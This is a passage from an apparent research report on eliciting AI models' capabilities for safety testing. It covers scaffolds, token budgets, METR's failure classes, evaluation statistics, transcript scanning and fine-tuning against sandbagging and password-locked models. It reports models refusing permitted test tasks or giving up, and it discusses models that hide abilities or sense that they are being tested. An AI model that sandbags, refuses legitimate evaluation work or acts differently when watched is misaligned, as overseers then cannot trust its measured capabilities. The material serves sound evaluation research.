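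Liu and Han's exceptions show how a scaffold can still matter. OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with one Qwen model. The lower scores coincided with replies that reached a length limit, which OpenCode does not continue. Testers would call these spurious failures. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a command line. Liu and Han also cite an earlier comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% when minimally connected to the benchmark and 73.4% when fully connected. Faults like these may cause some of the large gaps that other studies report.

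Scaffolds with similar success rates can use very different numbers of tokens. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models in three open-source scaffolds. Each model's success rates were within 8 points of each other across scaffolds, but the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of about 40. The measured effect of a scaffold also depends on how attempts are scored. On long AI research tasks, *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that changing the scaffold barely changed the best score from three attempts but changed the average more. Safety testers who want to know the most a model can do may therefore see less difference between scaffolds than people who need it to work every time.

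The type of task also matters. Developers train models heavily on programming, and Starace's large gaps come from web research. On the harder of two sets of questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the plain loop and 84% in a scaffold with separate roles for planning, acting and rating. GPT-5.5's gap on the same questions was 6 points. Planning itself probably added less than 28 points to Claude's score. That gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if they count as failures. The plain loop also had a full web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. Starace had switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, so the planning step may have replaced thinking that they would normally do.

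When testers build a scaffold for one benchmark, they can give it the tools and advice that the benchmark's tasks need. This probably explains the result from Kapoor and colleagues, whose specialised scaffolds included a custom interface for editing code and detailed directions for reproducing scientific results. Such a scaffold may also contain hints that a real user would not have. Kapoor and colleagues also found that the best scaffold depends on the model. Of two scaffolds for browsing the web, Claude models did better with one and OpenAI's models with the other.

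Feedback helps to explain the hidden-judge result. An agent repairing a program can stop when the tests pass, but an agent trying to satisfy a hidden judge sees only a score and cannot tell whether a much better one is possible. By default, agents in the experiment gave up early. The most effective sentence in the prompt told the agent that the task was learnable and that near-perfect scores were within reach. For GPT-5.5, that sentence alone raised the result from 0.133 to 0.412 on the experiment's scale. Starting a fresh agent with the old one's notes also helped, apparently because agents put in more effort when their context was short.

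Cruder pressure worked badly in the same experiment. When the scaffold answered every submission with an order to work harder, the agents in 13 of 15 runs said they had run out of ideas, with more than half of their ratings unused on average. When the scaffold told them that the task would end only after they had spent 95% of the ratings, they used up the rest on prompts they had already tested. A weakness of the successful sentence is that it gave the agent true information about the task that an outsider might not have, although an outsider could say the same thing without knowing whether it was true.

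### Larger token budgets

Extra tokens give an agent time to explore, notice a mistake and try another route. Older agents made little use of them, and METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues gave six newer models much larger token budgets than usual, used compaction to keep the conversations manageable, and let the models submit unlimited answers. In half of the runs, the agent learned whether each answer was correct.

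| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (program repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

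The gains on the two programming benchmarks were small partly because their budgets were already large. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%. HealthBench's usual budget, by contrast, is tiny, but extra tokens still added almost nothing. A model that gives medical advice in text cannot run a program and inspect the result, so it has little to work with after its first few answers. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

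Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points when agents were told whether they were right and 9.3 points when they weren't. Even the 9.3-point gain is generous, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct, including one the agent later abandoned. Someone without the answer key would not have known which answer to believe. Scoring only the first or the last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks.

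Longer attempts help more on cyber tasks than on most others, because an agent can usually see whether an attack worked. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the testing company Irregular, agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Each doubling adds about 5 points in that example, so the next 5 points would take 100 million tokens.

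An attacker could easily afford a run with the 50-million-token limit, which cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. If one run in five succeeded, each success would cost about $50. AISI and Irregular recommend calculating this cost per success at several budgets. The cost is high when the budget is too small for any run to succeed, falls as successes appear, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. For testers, the expense comes from repeating many tasks many times.

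A fixed token budget affects long tasks most. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person needs, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens finished The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

This is why the token budget has such a large effect on the time horizon. AISI's figures of two hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million are for an 80% chance of success, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. AISI says the longest task in that set takes a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. The larger budget also makes the field seem to be moving faster, with a trend about 60% steeper for models released over the past year.

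Larger token budgets may help less on software tasks. When METR worried that Claude Code had too few tokens, it raised the budget for Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed. AISI's cyber tasks are also becoming too easy to show an effect, since Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest ones with 2.5 million tokens. The institute has moved on to harder cyber ranges, where the choice of model can determine whether a range is solved at all. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two models that solved the hardest range did so in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards off, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

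### Has training already closed much of the gap?

Some researchers argue that the elicitation gap has shrunk, or at least has not grown, since GPT-4. Their main reason is reinforcement learning, in which a developer has a model try tasks many times, checks the results with a program, and reinforces the behaviour that succeeded. During this training the model practises using a command line, making plans and recovering from errors, which scaffolds once had to supply. So for tasks like those in training, the developer has in effect already done the elicitation, at least for the token budgets used in training.

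Scores on SWE-bench fit this account. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, GPT-4o scored from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold. With newer Claude and Gemini models, the companies' own scaffolds score only 2 to 4 points higher than the best open-source ones. These scores come from different teams and are not a controlled comparison, but Liu and Han's experiment supports the same conclusion. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of 11 coding agents, proposes but does not test the hypothesis that the first few parts of a scaffold bring steep gains and later ones bring very little.

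Results on token budgets complicate the argument that the gap has shrunk, because AISI found that newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones do. The same training that made models less dependent on a clever scaffold seems to have made them better at long, independent work. If so, the part of the gap due to scaffold design has shrunk, while the part due to a small fixed budget has grown. Some of those who think the gap has shrunk expect that very heavy spending on each task might produce results 6 to 12 months earlier than they would otherwise appear. AISI's cyber figures suggest slightly more, about 13 months. The larger budget raised the time horizon from two hours to 14, or about 2.8 doublings, and AISI had earlier estimated that horizons double every 4.7 months at the small budget.

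The argument is also much weaker for work that no program can check, as its supporters accept. In the hidden-judge experiment, two recent models made large gains with little effort. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the strongest Claude model gained the most on the harder questions. For work that can't be checked by a program, supporters of the argument propose the cautious assumption that, with better elicitation, a model could do as well on messy tasks as it already does on checkable ones. A tester who has seen a model finish eight-hour programming jobs would then assume that it could also plan a fraud that takes eight hours to plan, even if it failed when asked.

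That assumption gives testers a figure to work with, but there is no agreed way to match the difficulty of a fraud to that of a programming job. It may also be wrong for a model whose skills are uneven, or for one that holds back on some subjects. Developers train models to refuse many of the tasks that safety testers care about most, so reinforcement learning may have done little to bring out those abilities. A helpful-only version removes the refusals, but making up for the missing practice would take fine-tuning on the dangerous task itself.

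## How should an elicitation study be run and reported?

A team that tries twenty prompts and keeps the best may have picked one that scored well by chance, while a team that tries only two may have stopped too early. METR's elicitation guidelines describe a procedure for avoiding both mistakes. It aims for a test score close to what a moderate amount of further effort would reach, without requiring all of that effort first.

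### METR's procedure

Testers start with basic elicitation. They fine-tune the model, at least lightly, to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent, and they give it their best scaffold. At a minimum, the model must be able to reason step by step, use a command line and see the output, and keep working when a task exceeds its context window. If a new model follows instructions less reliably than its predecessors, testers need to do more of this work before they measure anything.

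They then run the agent on the dev set, read the failures and sort them into three classes. The table shows how these classes apply to the broken server.

| Class | Example | Reason | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The scaffold cuts off the instructions, or the model stops to ask for permission | A small fix removes the fault, and the same fix works on nearly any task | Fix it and rerun, repair it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success |
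| Real | The model misunderstands how certificates work | There is no obvious fix | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | The model double-checks every command and runs out of tokens | Telling it to hurry would help here but hurt on other tasks | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the dev set and leave any that remain |

Failures caused by bugs are always spurious. METR treats a failure that comes from a model's habits as spurious if an attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject could spot and correct the mistake. The mistake should also recur, mostly in the same direction, as when a model always expects tasks to be easier than they are. A model that misjudges its token needs in both directions has a real weakness. A failure caused by a missing fact is spurious if one line added to every prompt would supply the fact, as with today's date, and real if only one task needs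 it.

The testers fix what they can and run the dev set again. They must always deal with spurious failures, but they can stop working on the others once they have addressed every major type, or once they have addressed the five biggest and new types keep appearing. They run the test set only after they have finished these fixes. For each test run that still counts as a failure, they write a short account of what went wrong, so that an outsider can compare it with the transcript.

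Testers should reread the transcripts when they see certain results. Scores that vary widely between runs of the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, suggest an ambiguous instruction, an occasional crash or a lucky guess. Frequent failure on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. A dev score far above the test score suggests that the testers have overfitted the agent to the dev tasks, and METR recommends also testing a less tuned version in case the tuning is hurting performance.

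METR also wants testers to put a familiar reference model, such as GPT-4, through the whole procedure. If the model does much worse than expected, the procedure is probably at fault. Testers can go further by using a password-locked model, which has an ability but doesn't show it without the password.

The final attestation is that the testers know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. They only have to be unaware of any approach that would predictably produce a large gain. METR accepts that another team could still try 100 strategies and find such a gain within a week.

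METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses, and the same caveat applies to its three classes of failure. It had not confirmed by experiment that the classes are natural groups, or that failures in each class respond to further work as expected.

### A worked example

Suppose a team has finished with its dev set and runs its agent once on each of 50 test tasks in server administration. The agent solves 20. The team reads the other 30 transcripts and judges nine of the failures spurious. The connection to the model dropped in four of them, the model refused in three, and the agent waited in two for a confirmation that nobody was there to give. The team fixes these faults and reruns the nine tasks, and the agent solves six.

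| Treatment of the nine spurious failures | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them as failures | 20 of 50 | 40% |
| Fix the faults and rerun | 26 of 50 | 52% |
| Count them all as successes | 29 of 50 | 58% |

The 40% measures the agent as the team first assembled it. A company considering selling that agent might want this figure, but it is a poor guide to what someone could do with the agent after an afternoon of repairs. The 52% is the best single estimate of what the model can do without the obvious faults. The 58% is a cautious figure for testers who can't rerun the tasks and don't want to underestimate the model. It is harder to defend after the reruns, because the agent has then failed three of those tasks without a fault to explain the failure, although one more failure doesn't prove that it can't do them.

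If the company has promised extra safeguards at 50%, the first figure clears the model and the other two don't. The sampling error makes the decision harder still. At 52% on 50 tasks, the 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{50}} \approx 0.14$$

The true success rate on tasks of this kind could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 66%. This margin describes how far the result might have moved if the testers had drawn 50 other tasks. It doesn't mean that the rise from 40% to 52% was luck, since the testers know what went wrong in those runs and fixed it. Reducing the margin to 5 points either way would take nearly 400 tasks.

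Testers also have to be strict about which failures they call spurious, because a rerun gives the agent a second chance to pass. If the agent had an independent 40% chance of passing each task and the team reran all 30 failures, the agent would pass about 12 of them. The score would rise to 64% even though the agent had not improved.

### How the statistics go wrong

*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes tuning an agent on the data later used to score it as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The network, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, recommends three separate sets of tasks: two to five for hands-on exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final measurement.

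On a benchmark of 100 questions, that leaves 20 to 30 for the reported score, and with 25 the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. METR instead uses a small dev set and a larger test set when it measures time horizons. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items matters more. Its guidance is mainly for question sets, which are often large. A team with only 50 long agent tasks would do better to follow METR. Spurious failures recur across tasks almost by definition, so a small dev set should reveal most of them.

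Choosing a scaffold by its test score causes a similar problem even if nobody tunes anything. Suppose eight scaffolds are equally good and each gives the agent a 50% chance of passing each of 50 tasks. The best of the eight will score about 60% on average, by luck. Although overestimating a model's capability errs on the side of caution, the inflated score also makes the elicitation look better than it was, and a team that believes it has gained 10 points may stop searching or cut its safety margin. The team can avoid this by choosing the scaffold on the tuning tasks and running only the winner on the test set.

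Extra runs help less than people expect, and how much they help depends on what the score is supposed to describe. In NIST's *New Report* (2026), the US standards agency, which houses CAISI, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. For *n* tasks with *k* runs each, the standard error of the average score as an estimate of generalized accuracy is

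$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{k}\right)}$$

Here σ_b² is the variance between tasks, which is large when some tasks are easy for the agent and others are impossible. The variance within tasks, σ_w², is large when the agent passes a task on one run and fails it on the next. The first term drops out for benchmark accuracy because the tasks are fixed. If 60% of the variance in the 50-task example lies between tasks, the 95% margins are as follows.

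| What the score describes | One run per task | Six runs per task | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| These 50 tasks | ±9 points | ±4 points | 0 |
| All tasks of this kind | ±14 points | ±11 points | ±11 points |

Safety testers nearly always care about the second row, since no attacker will stick to the 50 test tasks. Once each task has been run a few times, only adding tasks will narrow that margin. NIST also shows that two tests with the same average score can differ in how much results vary between runs and between tasks. A group of models scored about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging logical arguments. Compared with the logic test, their results on the table problems varied less between runs of the same problem but more from one problem to another.

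Correlated tasks widen the margin again. If the 50 tasks are really ten servers with five faults each, an agent that can't find its way around one server may fail all five of its tasks. With *m* tasks in each group and a correlation of ρ between them, the effective number of tasks is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With *m* = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the 50 tasks carry as much information as about 17 independent ones, and the margin grows from 14 points to 24. Statistical models that group related tasks can account for this. NIST recommends generalized linear mixed models, which can estimate both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model, but they require more assumptions. UK AISI's *Science of Evaluations* series includes a similar tool, HiBayES, from May 2025.

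Testers who run two agents on the same tasks can compare them better by looking at which results changed than by comparing totals. Suppose a new prompt raises an agent's score from 20 tasks to 26. If the agent gained six tasks and lost none, a split that one-sided would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. If it gained 16 and lost 10, chance would produce a difference at least that large about a third of the time. A reader who has only the two totals can still check the uncertainty in each score. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% interval is 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 may be no better.

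### The British protocol

UK AISI standardised its elicitation experiments over two months in 2025. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the institute's checklist, which has three purposes. For scientific rigour, researchers set a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot before the main experiment, and they guard against leaks between the tuning and test data. To share knowledge, they report results in a common format, including the techniques that failed, so that the next team doesn't repeat them. The third purpose is what the institute calls craftsmanship, which means catching egregious failures, making sure the model uses its tools properly, and trying every prompting technique that might help.

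Reporting failed techniques saves time and also helps readers judge the successful ones. An 8-point gain from a new scaffold is more likely to be due to chance if the team tried thirty scaffolds than if it tried two.

The institute also uses elicitation experiments to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. In the server example, a team could report one score for a novice with a plain prompt and another for a group that can build its own scaffold. Officials can learn more from these separate scores than from a single maximum, though somebody still has to judge what each kind of attacker could do.

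### Reading the transcripts

METR's classes are only useful if someone reads the failures, but long agent tasks produce far more text than a team can read. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) examined 6,390 transcripts, many longer than 10,000 words, from nine models that attempted 71 hacking puzzles ten times each. The headline result looked normal, in that newer models solved more tasks and the best model from each of two unnamed developers solved 55% of them at least once.

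The researchers first read some failed attempts by hand, then searched the whole collection for the problems they had noticed. One model, labelled B4, had refused the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It kept submitting its refusal as an answer, calling the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Its pass rate therefore did not measure whether it could solve almost a third of the tasks. The developer's usage-policy warning appeared in 31% of another model's transcripts.

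Three other models also gave up. On a sample of unsolved tasks, 20–60% of their messages were claims that the problem was unsolvable, requests for more information or instructions to the user. One of the three wrote long farewell letters. All three used a tool in fewer than 75% of their turns, although the scaffold's instructions required one in every turn. Two models that the testers had set to high reasoning effort hardly used their reasoning mode.

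Most of these are, or may be, spurious failures in METR's sense. The researchers did not fix them and rerun the tasks, so the study does not show how much they lowered the scores. UK AISI thinks B4 might have done much better. In the sampled transcripts, the newest model from each developer almost never gave up or asked for help, so this fault may be becoming less common, although one of those two models was the one with the policy warnings.

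Checking transcripts with a language model is fairly cheap. Checking 90 long failed transcripts for one kind of statement cost about £30, and at that rate checking all 6,390 would cost a little over £2,000. Verifying the model's judgments is harder, and the institute had only spot-checked them.

To make this easier, the institute and Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, an open-source program that runs such checks on thousands of transcripts at once. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* calls each check a scanner. Some come ready-made, including scanners for refusals, signs that a model knows it is being tested, and attempts to use tools that aren't available.

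*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) combines the practice of several testing groups, including the UK institute, CAISI and METR, into seven steps: define a question, organise the transcripts, read some, sharpen the question, build a scanner, validate it and use the results. In the paper's example, a model scores unexpectedly low on Cybench. The researchers read a few transcripts and find refusals, so they search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous". The search misses many refusals because models word them in different ways. The researchers then use a language model as the scanner, sorting each attempt into no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal or critical refusal. In early trials the scanner sometimes started to solve the hacking puzzle instead of grading the attempt, so they had to rewrite its instructions.

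Choosing which transcripts to read takes skill. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading attempts that ended close to a token limit, tasks whose results vary widely between runs, and cases where a model solved a hard task but failed an easy one. They also recommend reading suspiciously short successes, which may involve cheating. Testers still need a random sample to estimate how common a problem is, and finding no instances in that sample doesn't rule the problem out. If they read 30 randomly chosen failures and find no refusals, refusals could still account for nearly 10% of all failures.

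Validating the scanner means comparing its labels with human labels, including on transcripts it didn't flag. This is essential when the problem is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 transcripts contain a refusal, and a scanner catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 45 real refusals and about 48 false ones, so a team that reran every flagged task would give the agent dozens of unwarranted second attempts.

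### What a report should disclose

A reader who sees only "52%" cannot tell which of these problems the testers avoided. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard covers the threat the test is meant to represent, how the testers built and graded the test, how they elicited the model's capabilities, how the model and any human comparison group performed, and how the developer interpreted the results. Much of it would apply equally well to cybersecurity.

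Two of the standard's less obvious items are especially useful for elicitation. The developer should state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether it set those criteria in advance. It should also report results under alternative conditions, such as with and without a tool, to show how sensitive the score is to the testers' choices. The standard also covers how long the developer allowed for interpreting the results before release, and whether anyone notable disagreed.

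McCaslin and colleagues want to prevent omissions that mislead readers or leave them unable to interpret a result. Some companies, for example, have published results only for models with their safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if somebody got around them. OpenAI changed a biology test for its o3 model from multiple choice to open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can't interpret the result without a full account of what changed.

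In official guidance from 2026, the International Network asks testers to record every change they make during elicitation, the reason for it and its effect, and to list the settings they discarded. Testers should also name the company that ran the model for them, because some providers save money by storing a model's weights less precisely, which can weaken the model. Comparing a few early results with the developer's published scores can reveal this problem.

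ISED adds conflicts of interest to the minimum that testers should disclose. For the invented server study, the main entries might look like this.

| Subject | What the team reports | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider, safeguards switched off | Mistaking a refusal or a degraded copy for inability |
| Elicitation | Three scaffolds and 14 prompts tried on separate tasks, with the result of each | Hiding how little, or how much, the team tried |
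| Result | 40%, 52% and 58%, with a margin of 14 points at 52% | Treating one figure as exact |
| Failures | The cause of each of the 24 that remain after the reruns | Passing off bugs as limits of the model |
| Decision rule | Set in advance: no extra safeguards only if the whole interval is below 50% | Choosing the rule after seeing the score |
| Interests | The developer paid for the test and reviewed the report | Mistaking the team for a disinterested party |

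Under that rule, the company would have to add the safeguards, since the interval runs up to 66%.

Full disclosure can do harm, because publishing the test tasks contaminates them and publishing a successful prompt for a dangerous task gives it to attackers. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement about them. ISED similarly separates what the public, trusted institutions and the developer should receive. Withholding details is most damaging to reports on elicitation, because the prompt or scaffold that changed the result is often the detail an outsider most needs to see.

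All of this guidance has gaps. McCaslin and colleagues point out that their standard addresses the quality of reporting, not of the test. A company could comply by truthfully reporting that it used one prompt and no tools. The International Network's guidance doesn't cover designing new tests or interpreting results, and it refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents. In January 2026 CAISI released a draft on automated benchmarks for comment, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft recommends stating uncertainty and making only qualified claims, and warns that such benchmarks suit tasks with stable, checkable answers (Smith, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, 2026). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a further draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027,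 on uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something compared with the tools they already have.

### Can a checklist replace judgement?

Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (January 2024) called evaluation at the time "much more an art than a science". It cited research in which small changes to a prompt's format moved some models' accuracy by up to 76 points. It compared the field to early aviation, where pioneers first worked out how to fly, then agreed informally on good practice, and only later developed formal standards backed by statistics. By that comparison, testing has reached the middle stage. It has shared software, published protocols and draft government guidance, but no agreed number for how much effort is enough.

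Eighteen months later UK AISI still called elicitation "part science, part craft" and found that methods often transferred poorly from one model or task to another. It treated the more intuitive parts of its checklist as norms that would change with experience.

A checklist works well for steps that people know about but skip. Anthropic's first-year review found that some basic techniques were missing, and a one-line checklist item for each would have caught the omission. Checklist items would also work for separating the tuning tasks from the test tasks, recording the number of runs and reading a random sample of failures. An outsider can verify all of these steps from the logs.

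Classifying failures takes more judgment. In the server example, the nine spurious failures were clear-cut, but another team might also excuse five attempts in which the agent gave up early, which would raise the most generous score from 58% to 68%. A stricter team that accepted only the connection faults and one of the refusals would get 50%. Labeling choices can therefore change the result by more than the 14-point sampling margin, and confidence intervals don't account for this. Two teams could label the same failures independently, then measure their agreement with the statistic that testers already use for graders. They could also try to fix a sample of the failures they had labeled real, to check how many were.

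Inventing a fix is even harder to reduce to a checklist. A checklist could have included encouragement as something for the testers in the hidden-judge experiment to try, but only after somebody had found that it worked. Testers can use language models for part of the search, since they can write and test prompts in bulk, but this makes it easier to overfit the tuning tasks.

Good procedure doesn't settle which claims a measurement supports. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, argues that safety evaluations are experiments and that readers should ask this question about them. Finding errors planted in written laboratory instructions doesn't show that a model can help someone whose experiment has failed. The team with the 50 servers could follow every rule and still know little about how its agent would perform on a network that people are defending.

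ISED warns that overly rigid standards could encourage gaming, and filling in a long form also takes time away from the search for better methods. The most direct check on a team's elicitation skill is to have a second team try to beat its score, as METR suggests. The second team would get the same model, the same tuning tasks and a fixed budget, and neither team would have seen the test tasks before. A gain of 2 points would suggest that the first team's attestation is sound, while a gain of 20 would show that the first team missed something, even if its paperwork was complete.

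## What can fine-tuning reveal that prompting misses?

A second team trying to beat the first team's score can also train the model. Prompts, tools and scaffolds change a model's input and what happens to its output, while fine-tuning changes its weights. Fine-tuning can therefore bring out an ability that the testers' prompts miss because the model refuses, lacks practice or is sandbagging.

In supervised fine-tuning, testers collect demonstrations (examples of a task done well) and adjust the weights to make the model more likely to produce them. For the broken server, each demonstration would be the transcript of a successful repair. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, only a scorer that recognises a successful repair. The model may find a method that nobody could have demonstrated, but there is no success to reinforce if every attempt fails.

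### Telling an old ability from a new one

If fine-tuning raises a model's score from 25% to 90%, the training either brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. The difference hardly matters if the developer plans to publish the weights, because attackers can do the same training. It matters a good deal if the model stays on the developer's servers, because a user might stumble on a prompt that unlocks an existing ability, or the model might start using it unprompted. Neither could happen with an ability that only the testers' training created.

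Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that accuracy can't separate the two cases. Both can start from the same score, and both can improve with more data. They propose measuring how much information the model absorbs from the training examples. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of *p* needs −log₂ *p* bits to record that answer, so good predictions cost few bits. The excess description length is

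$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n L_{\text{test}}$$

Here *ℓᵢ* is the number of bits the model needs for answer *i* just before it trains on that answer, *n* is the number of training examples, and *L*_test is the average number of bits it needs for a new answer after training.

Suppose two models are fine-tuned on 100 four-option questions, and both start by guessing at random, which gives a loss of 2 bits per answer. The first model already has the ability. Its loss drops to 0.2 bits after one example and stays there, for a total of 2 + 99 × 0.2 = 21.8 bits. At 0.2 bits each, 100 new answers would total 20 bits, so the EDL is 1.8 bits. The second model has to learn the subject, and its loss falls steadily from 2 bits to 0.2 over the 100 questions. Its total is 110 bits, so its EDL is 90 bits. Both models start and finish with the same score, but the second has absorbed 50 times as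 much information.

One example can be enough for the first model because the example only has to show what the testers want. Donoway and colleagues use the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all reasonable replies. A model that can already produce all three needs one demonstration to pick the right kind. Teaching a model something new takes more examples because the training data has to cover everything the model lacks. If a task draws on ten separate facts and each example shows one of them at random, it takes about 29 examples on average to cover all ten.

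These are simplified models of learning, but experiments support the same conclusion. *Bits That Count* (2026) tested several families of models on tasks that included arithmetic, science questions and reading comprehension, and found that bringing out an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) limited how many of a model's parameters training could change. Adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a model with only pre-training and a fully fine-tuned one, and adjusting thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Large models have billions of parameters, and a hundred of them can store little new knowledge.

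Some of those gains may come from learning the answer format. A model that solves a problem but leaves out the phrase the scorer looks for will score zero, and a single demonstration will fix that. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the bits in the answer itself. The measure also depends on the training method, so testers can compare two models only if they train both the same way.

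A simpler check is to keep the training set small, so that the model can learn little from it, and then test the model on held-out tasks. If an agent trains on three repairs of a web server and then gets better at repairing databases, it probably did not learn database repair from the demonstrations. But the held-out tasks have to differ enough from the training examples. When Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trained models on one winning game of tic-tac-toe, most of them then won nearly every game. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen.

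A control model shows how much the training improves a model that is hiding nothing. Taylor and colleagues used a small Llama model as a control, and training on a single demonstration raised its score on one set of reasoning problems by 10 percentage points. If a suspect model gained 12 points from the same training, testers would have little reason to think it had been holding back.

### Models with a known hidden ability

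To test whether fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they can measure. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained each model to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password, and could then compare the result with the model's performance when given the password.

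The natural measure is the share of the gap that the elicitation recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{elicited} - \text{locked}}{\text{unlocked} - \text{locked}}$$

If a model scores 5% when locked, 45% with the password and 37% after fine-tuning, then fine-tuning has recovered (37 − 5)/(45 − 5), or 80%, of the hidden performance. With an ordinary model, the testers would see a rise of 32 points but couldn't know that 8 more were available.

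Greenblatt and colleagues locked models of about 7 billion parameters, mostly by training them to imitate a 1-billion-parameter model. The tasks were writing programs, solving math problems, explaining bugs in programs, and answering questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge.

| What the testers had | What they recovered |
|---|---|
| Good demonstrations | Most of the hidden performance, often from a single demonstration, though MMLU took a few hundred |
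| Demonstrations from a mediocre model | More than the mediocre model's own score, but often far less than the password gave, however many demonstrations they used |
| Good demonstrations from one subject or level of difficulty | Usually as much as with demonstrations from all of them, with more variation on MMLU |
| No demonstrations, only a way to tell right answers from wrong ones | Most of the hidden performance if the locked model sometimes succeeded, and little if it almost never did |

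MMLU probably needed more examples because each answer is a single letter, which gives the model much less to learn from than a program or a written solution. Reinforcement learning did badly on the mathematics problems when the locked model imitated the 1-billion-parameter model, which almost never found a correct solution to reinforce.

When Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities in 2024, it fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues think their result for mediocre demonstrations weakens the conclusions anyone can draw from that test, because the newer model may have learned to copy the older one's limits.

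Training a locked model on the weak model's own answers also slightly raised its score on two of the four tasks, even though those answers were no better than what it already produced. Apparently, almost any further training weakens some of the locks. The effect was small compared with the gains from good demonstrations, so it explains only a little of the recovery.

### When a prompt is enough

*The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025), compared several elicitation techniques on models with hidden abilities. Some of the models were password-locked, and others were "circuit-broken", named after a technique that disrupts a model's internal representation of a subject. The elicitation techniques included worked examples in the prompt, training against refusals and supervised fine-tuning. According to Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) in *Exploration Hacking*,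 the results showed that methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective.

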